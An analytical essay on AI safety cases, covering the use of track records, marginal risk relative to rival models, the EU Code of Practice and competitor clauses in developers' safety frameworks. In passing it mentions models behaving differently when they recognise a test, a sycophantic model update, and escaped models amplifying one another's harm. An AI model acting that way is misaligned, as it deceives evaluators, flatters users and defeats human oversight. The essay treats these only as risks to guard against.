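*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer can make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted although it has the ability, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. A clean record can support any of the first three, but its relevance to the next version depends on which one it supports. If version A never helped with an attack because it didn't know how, its record is weak evidence about version B once B has learned. If A knew how and refused, the record's relevance depends on whether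 B still refuses after its further training.

Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. The evidence can include data from real use, and the arguments can include comparison with another system. They allow reasoning by analogy, among other kinds, which means inferring that something true of one case is probably true of another because the two are alike in relevant ways.

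An analogy between two deployments has to account for any human review of the model's output. Suppose one hospital has used version A to draft 20,000 discharge letters, doctors have read every letter before it went out, and no patient has come to harm. A second hospital plans to use the same model and prompt for similar patients, but to send the letters without review. If doctors at the first hospital corrected dangerous mistakes in 40 letters, the second hospital should expect to send about 40 dangerous letters in its first 20,000.

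Developers also have to update a safety case as the system changes. In older industries, engineers can usually leave a safety case unchanged until the next design change or round of certification. Lee and colleagues build on proposals for "dynamic" safety cases, which link each claim to live measurements. For example, a developer might claim that its model refuses at least 99 percent of a fixed set of fraud requests. If an update lowered the rate to 97 percent, software would flag the claim and everything that depended on it.

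They also propose a registry of all approved safety cases, so that a regulator could trace what changed between versions. The registry could have shown at once which of Anthropic's ratings depended on the one the company revised in August. But live measurements cover only what somebody thought to measure. They wouldn't have caught the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

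### A safety case for version B

The developer of version B can now argue, in a short safety case, that it can offer version B, with its tools, to all current users of version A because serious harm will be rare enough to accept.

| Premise | Evidence the developer needs | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People would have noticed serious harm from version A and traced it | Reviewers find most of the harmful examples that the developer plants in A's logs, and a search of old test runs turns up nothing serious | Reviewers miss most of the planted examples, or an outsider finds a serious harm that the developer missed |
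| 2. Version A had enough exposure | For each risk, a count of the uses in which that harm could have occurred | Few or no relevant uses |
| 3. Version B resembles version A in what drives the risk | The same harmful requests put to both final versions, with the acceptable difference fixed in advance | B complies more often than that, or behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| 4. People will use version B in similar conditions | Logs from a small release of B, showing its tasks, tools, filters and length of sessions | Many users move to riskier work, or A's record depended on a filter that B lacks |
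| 5. Version A's risk was acceptable | A limit on expected harm that a named person set before seeing the results | Expected harm exceeds the limit, or the only argument is that A was already on sale |

The premises interact, so the developer has to assess them together. Suppose the developer has set a limit of 20 serious harms a year and expects version B to have five billion conversations in that time. If reviewers catch every harm, version A's clean record is consistent with up to 15 harms in that many conversations, and the case passes. If they find only 30 percent of the planted examples, the record is consistent with about 50, and the case fails. The developer would then have to improve its detection or openly accept a higher limit.

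Premise 2 fails for some risks even in ordinary chat. Version A had about a thousand conversations about growing a dangerous pathogen, too few to rule out a rate of serious help as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, five thousand such conversations with version B could include up to 15 cases of serious help. For this risk, the developer needs a different argument, such as expert tests showing that version B can't give serious help or that its filters hold up against determined attackers.

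To support premise 3, the developer has to test the exact version it plans to release and be willing to stop if the result is bad, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It should also have an outsider repeat some of the tests, because the developer benefits from finding the two versions alike.

The case fails as it stands because version B has tools and version A had none, so the developer should divide the claim in two. It can use version A's record, along with fresh tests, to support releasing version B as a chat model. To support releasing the tools, it needs a record from version B itself. It should start by giving the tools to a small group of users, having a person approve payments and deletions, and counting the actions that this person or the software blocks. It can admit more users as that record grows, but it has to re-examine the affected premises whenever it changes the weights, the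 tools or the safeguards.

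## Arguments from models already on the market

Building a safety record for version B's tools could take months, so its developer may cite the records of rivals' models instead. Suppose ten other companies have each sold a model with similar tools for a year, and no catastrophe has followed. The developer concludes that it can release version B too.

A developer that points to rivals' models already on the market could be making either of two arguments. The track-record argument is that those models have proved safe and the next version is like them, so it is safe too. The marginal-risk argument is that the next version adds little to what people can already do with the rivals' models.

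The marginal-risk argument can succeed even when the track-record argument fails. Suppose criminals use the ten rival models in 100 serious attacks a year. After version B is released, they use it in ten attacks a year, nine of which would otherwise have happened with a rival's model. The total rises from 100 to 101, so version B adds very little risk, even though the rivals' models are clearly unsafe. Conversely, the rivals' models may have a good record because none of them can break into a well-defended network. If version B can, it adds a great deal of risk.

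Evidence for one argument can therefore count against the other. News that a rival's model had helped with an attack would weaken the claim that such models are safe but support the claim that version B adds little risk. A developer that switches between the two arguments can use almost any news in its favour, so it should commit to one before looking at the evidence.

### What rivals' records show

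The track-record argument depends on the same five premises as before, with the ten rival models replacing version A. Most of these premises are harder to support for another developer's model.

Models already on the market provide little evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. If ten models each go one year without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the risk is about 26 percent per model per year. Even if each model had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 90 percent chance that none of the ten caused one that year.

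The record may also be less clean than it looks, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had incidents that took months to become public. If three of the ten rivals had a serious incident, and each incident had a one in five chance of becoming public within the year, there would still be about a 50% chance that the public heard of none of them in that time.

Version B's developer also can't see what kept the rivals' models safe. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies may keep safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and that watching a model's behaviour may not reveal all of them. Even a company's knowledge of its own model can be incomplete. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 while still working out whether it had passed a danger threshold. The rivals' users may also differ from version B's. If only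 law firms use a model, and a lawyer approves every action, its safety record is little evidence of what the public would do with version B.

A survey of models on sale also leaves out those that were suspended or shelved. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release in June 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it. Models still on sale have often passed some kind of check, so their record is weak evidence about an unchecked model.

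Insurers face a similar problem because they base prices on past losses. This works well for cars, since one driver's crash rarely causes another's. But thousands of companies may depend on the same AI model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 such companies, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of losing $100,000 because of the model. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling about $10 million, with little variation from year to year.

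An insurer might cover 10,000 companies that use the same AI model, with a 1 percent chance each year that a fault in the model costs every company $100,000. The average cost is $10 million a year, the same as if each company faced that risk separately, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim, and a price based on those ten years would be far too low. An insurer can limit its losses by capping its total payout or excluding AI losses from its policies, but a regulator that relies on the same clean record can't limit the public's losses this way.

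### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of the marginal-risk argument, focusing on models with publicly available weights. It argues that the debate about these models often overlooks what people could do without them. For example, an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of that information is already on the internet.

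They proposed six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

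Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They stressed that this made the studies insufficient to show that open models increased the risk, but not wrong.

They then applied the framework to two cases and reached different conclusions, which shows that it doesn't automatically favour release. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open model. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models let non-experts make them of specific people, sometimes on a phone, and had already caused documented harm.

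Kapoor and colleagues' result for security flaws assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Both assumptions can go out of date. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and defenders can use such a model too, so the marginal risk of an open model might still be low. But someone would have to repeat the analysis before relying on it.

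Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their framework was not a complete method for deciding on a release. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. A developer that shows a low marginal risk for a list of known threats has therefore made only part of the case for release.

### Marginal to what?

The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines, including human performance, the models available at some past date, a company's own previous model and a competitor's current one. Suppose a novice who attempts a certain attack with version B's help has a 5.5 percent chance of success.

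| Baseline | Chance of success | What version B adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 percent | 4.5 percentage points |
| Models from 2023 | 2 percent | 3.5 percentage points |
| Best rival model today | 5 percent | 0.5 percentage points |

All three answers are correct, but a developer that compares version B only with today's best rival leaves out most of the risk that AI has added. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological or chemical capability if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release can't make a model look less dangerous by that measure.

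The comparison with today's best rival doesn't support premise 5 either. If a 5 percent chance of success is unacceptable, version B's 5.5 percent is too. The developer can fairly reply that the rival's 5 percent would remain even if version B were kept off the market. That is a good reason for a regulator to deal with all the models together, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable.

Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That is reasonable if the existing system is acceptably safe, as European railway rules require of a reference system. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They do find similar reasoning in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk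 if others already work with it, but strict rules cover all those laboratories.

### When one more model adds risk

A new model can add harm even if it is only as risky as today's best rival. For misuse, the marginal-risk argument holds only if criminals know about the rival and can easily switch to it. Suppose 1,000 of version B's users want help with fraud, and a rival's model would provide it. If version B refuses, 300 of them find the rival and the other 700 give up. If the developer removes the refusals because help is available elsewhere, all 1,000 get help.

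Criminals can also combine models. One might be good at planning an attack and another at writing the code, so a criminal using both could do more harm than with either alone. Comparing version B with each rival separately would miss this.

If a new model causes accidents at the same rate as its rivals, its marginal risk from accidents is zero only if it attracts no new use. Suppose version B and its rivals all give seriously harmful health advice once in a million conversations, and version B has a billion conversations in its first year. Version B then gives such advice 1,000 times. If 800 million of its conversations would otherwise have taken place with a rival, 200 of those cases are additional.

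The risk of a catastrophe can add up across models even when each model's risk is small. The table assumes that each model independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year.

| Number of models | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Added by the last model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 1 percentage point |
| 10 | 9.6 percent | 0.91 percentage points |
| 50 | 39.5 percent | 0.61 percentage points |
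| 100 | 63.4 percent | 0.37 percentage points |

The hundredth model is as dangerous as the first but adds less than half as much to the total risk, because a catastrophe is already likely without it. A rule that allowed any release adding less than half a percentage point would therefore block the first model and allow the hundredth. Williams and colleagues suggest that several models that had escaped human control could amplify one another's harmful behaviour, which would make the total risk higher than in the table.

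Capabilities can rise step by step across companies, as they can over a chain of reference models, without any company taking more than one step. Each company could truthfully report a small marginal risk. To prevent this buildup, a regulator could fix the baseline at a past date or limit the total risk, which someone would then have to estimate.

### Market comparisons in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice uses the market mainly as a source of information. Measure 3.1 requires companies to gather evidence that isn't tied to one model, and suggests methods such as analysing the capabilities of other models on the market and reviewing past incidents. Companies then use this evidence to design their tests and estimate the risk. For version B, a market analysis might show that hospitals already face attacks by similar agents, or that version B would be the first model able to carry out such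 an attack.

Measure 4.1 makes it hard to argue that version B is acceptable because its rivals are no better. It requires a company to justify how its criteria keep each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable, and a comparison with rivals doesn't do that by itself. But Williams and colleagues think it is unclear whether EU rules allow companies to weaken their safety measures on the basis of such a comparison.

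Under Commitment 6 of the Code, companies must protect their models from theft and unauthorised access, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is a marginal-risk argument, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download a more capable one, whether or not that one is safe.

The argument is stronger for downloadable models than for most other comparisons with rivals. Anyone can test a downloadable model, so the company doesn't have to guess at its capabilities. Its developer also can't recall the copies, whereas a rival could withdraw a hosted model or add filters to it. The exemption covers only security, so the company still has to assess version B's risks and keep whatever refusals and filters it needs.

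The Code doesn't specify how to compare models with different strengths. Version B might be worse than a downloadable model at most tasks but better at designing pathogens, and a thief might want it for that ability. Since the Code's purpose is to reduce systemic risk, companies should compare the dangerous capabilities separately.

The exemption also lets one company's release change the duties of others. Suppose three closed models score 50, 60 and 70 on a reliable test of dangerous capabilities, and the best downloadable model scores 55. Only the closed model that scores 50 is exempt. If another company then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, all three become exempt, even if publishing them was a serious mistake.

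### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Several developers make similar comparisons in their own policies. Williams and colleagues found that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of these referred, directly or indirectly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Role of other companies' models in its 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
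| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if publicly available models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
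| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's test most clearly shows how this reasoning can fail. If two companies each have a model that could enable the same attack, neither model counts as critical under the test, because the attack could still occur using the other. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who gets a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable.

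OpenAI's clause has more conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the rival has released or developed such a model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI argues that a careless rival would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it.

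The requirement to be more protective than the rival provides little protection on its own. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous answers and the rival's stopped 50, OpenAI could go down to 51 and still meet the requirement, while letting through 49 instead of one. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase and would have to decide with limited knowledge of the rival's model. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

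Anthropic's policy has moved further. In 2023 it allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it allowed looser restrictions whenever a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. The company promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to reduce it, so it at least recognised that a small marginal risk doesn't make the total acceptable.

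Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors and weakens the company's promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

According to GovAI, Anthropic gave two reasons for the new policy. The first was that if Anthropic slowed down while others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a danger threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This second problem applies to any policy in which a company grades its own models, though having outsiders do the grading would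 also reduce it.

The first reason goes beyond marginal risk, because it implies that a release can make the world safer by keeping a careful company in the lead. That may be true, but every leading company can believe that it is the careful one. If three companies are roughly level and each will pause only with a clear lead, none will pause, even if all three would prefer to stop together.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, some citing their competitors. Reviewers on its expert panel said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But these proposals depended on companies in several countries stopping at the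 same time under terms that others could verify, and no company had promised to go first.

A competitor clause permits a company to lower its safety standards but doesn't require it to. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, which contains the clause. The new version would be safer if it required OpenAI to show an independent evaluator its evidence about a rival's safeguards before weakening its own.
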